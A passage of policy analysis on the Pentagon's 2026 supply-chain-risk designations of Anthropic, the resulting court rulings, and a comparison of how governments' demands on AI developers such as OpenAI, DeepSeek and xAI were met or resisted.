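Anthropic sued over both designations, and the two courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

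The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the government needs, and the majority thought training restrictions into each new version of Claude could qualify. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant sabotage and deception, and that a contractor that openly states its conditions does neither.

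As a result, the government cannot enforce its wider measures, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that other federal agencies can still use Anthropic's products. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

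Anthropic did not give way. On the day of Hegseth's announcement, its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that no punishment would change its position on the two limits. It revised its general usage policy in November, adding provisions on weapons development. But eight days after the new policy took effect, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, was still complaining on television about Anthropic's terms. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company bars the use of Claude for managing battles and developing weapons. Anthropic describes its limits more narrowly, but by either description it had not agreed to all lawful uses.

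Lin's injunction suspended the most damaging measures after only a month, so Anthropic never felt their full effect. The episode therefore doesn't prove that a determined developer can withstand pressure even from the American government. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime, and Lin answered that it rose because the injunction had protected the company.

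The Pentagon also got much of what it wanted without changing Anthropic's mind. The company's two limits had the same weakness as a pause in one country, because a customer who disliked them could go to another developer. By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. In May, eight companies agreed to supply AI to its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Some of these agreements may also contain limits. OpenAI's was supposed to include a "safety layer". Amodei called this theatre in an internal message, and later apologised for the message's tone.

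The Pentagon could have achieved the same result without threatening anyone. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep providing Claude at nominal cost until it had done so. The Pentagon had a serious reason to stop buying Claude, because it did not want a private company deciding which lawful operations its software would support. Forbidding thousands of other companies to deal with Anthropic needed a much stronger justification. Both laws let officials exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, which is close to the principle of necessity. Lin found nothing in the government's records about which milder measures it had considered. The appeals court accepted that a "clean break" from Claude was quicker and more certain than examining every use of it, but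 that was a reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, not to make other companies boycott Anthropic.

It is also uncertain whether Anthropic could have ended its punishment by giving in. Government lawyers argued in court that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company punishment. The appeals court believed that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which suggests that accepting would have been enough. Hegseth called his decision final, but on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

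In this episode, officials used a security power to punish a company for keeping limits that it considered necessary for safety. People who want governments to have stronger powers over AI developers usually imagine the reverse, a careful government restraining a reckless company. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and becoming a national security threat. A developer deciding whether to adopt its own limit now has to consider that it might lose more than a contract over that limit. The episode strengthens the case for letting developers appeal quickly to a judge. It is not an argument against every power to restrict them, since a government that wants to weaken their limits can already use procurement law to do it.

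### Narrow demands and a way out

Sabatini and Isard's advice about sanctions, to choose a limited aim and announce it at the start, might apply to AI developers too.

| Measure | What the government demanded | How the developer could end it | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, from 2022 | Nothing from individual developers | It could not | Carried on with fewer or weaker chips |
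| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Clearer information, a right to object, an age check | Meet a published list of conditions | Met most of them within a month |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | An account of its data practices, and compliance with European law | Accept that the law applied | Denied that it did |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Compliance with Korean privacy law | Correct the faults the regulator had found | Revised its privacy policy |
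| Southeast Asia and Grok, 2026 | An end to sexual images of real people | Show that it had acted | Restricted the tool, imperfectly |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Permission for "all lawful uses" | Disputed in court | Refused and sued |

The chip controls came with no demand for developers to meet, but in three of the four privacy and image cases, developers made at least some of the changes regulators wanted. In all three, they knew what to do and had good reason to expect that doing it would restore their access. DeepSeek's response in Italy shows that a clear demand is not enough if the developer denies that the regulator has authority over it.

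The Pentagon's demand concerned a single contract clause and was as narrow and easy to check as any in the table, but it still failed. Uncertainty over whether giving in would have helped may be part of the reason, but Anthropic also said that the two limits were essential to its founding purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, could add a form to its website without giving up anything it cared about. Researchers who study sanctions between states also find that a target is more likely to concede when less is at stake.

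The demands that worked were clear, but they were also easy to meet, so it is hard to tell how much their clarity mattered. Separating the two effects would require cases in which a government made a clear demand that was hard to meet or a vague one that was easy to meet. The Pentagon's demand is almost the only such case.

With so few cases, luck could also explain the pattern. If a narrow demand had only an even chance of working, three or more successes in four attempts would happen nearly a third of the time. The four cases are also not independent, since regulators in different countries learned from one another and developers often faced several regulators at once. All four made the news, so they exclude cases where a regulator privately persuaded a developer to change something, or tried and failed.

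The restrictions in the table are not much like a forced pause, because none of them stopped a developer from training a model, and only the chip controls affected how quickly anyone could build a more powerful one. A halt to training would be fairly easy to define and, for the largest runs, to check, but a developer would have to give up far more than OpenAI did in Italy. A government that relied on fines to enforce a halt should therefore expect resistance like Anthropic's.
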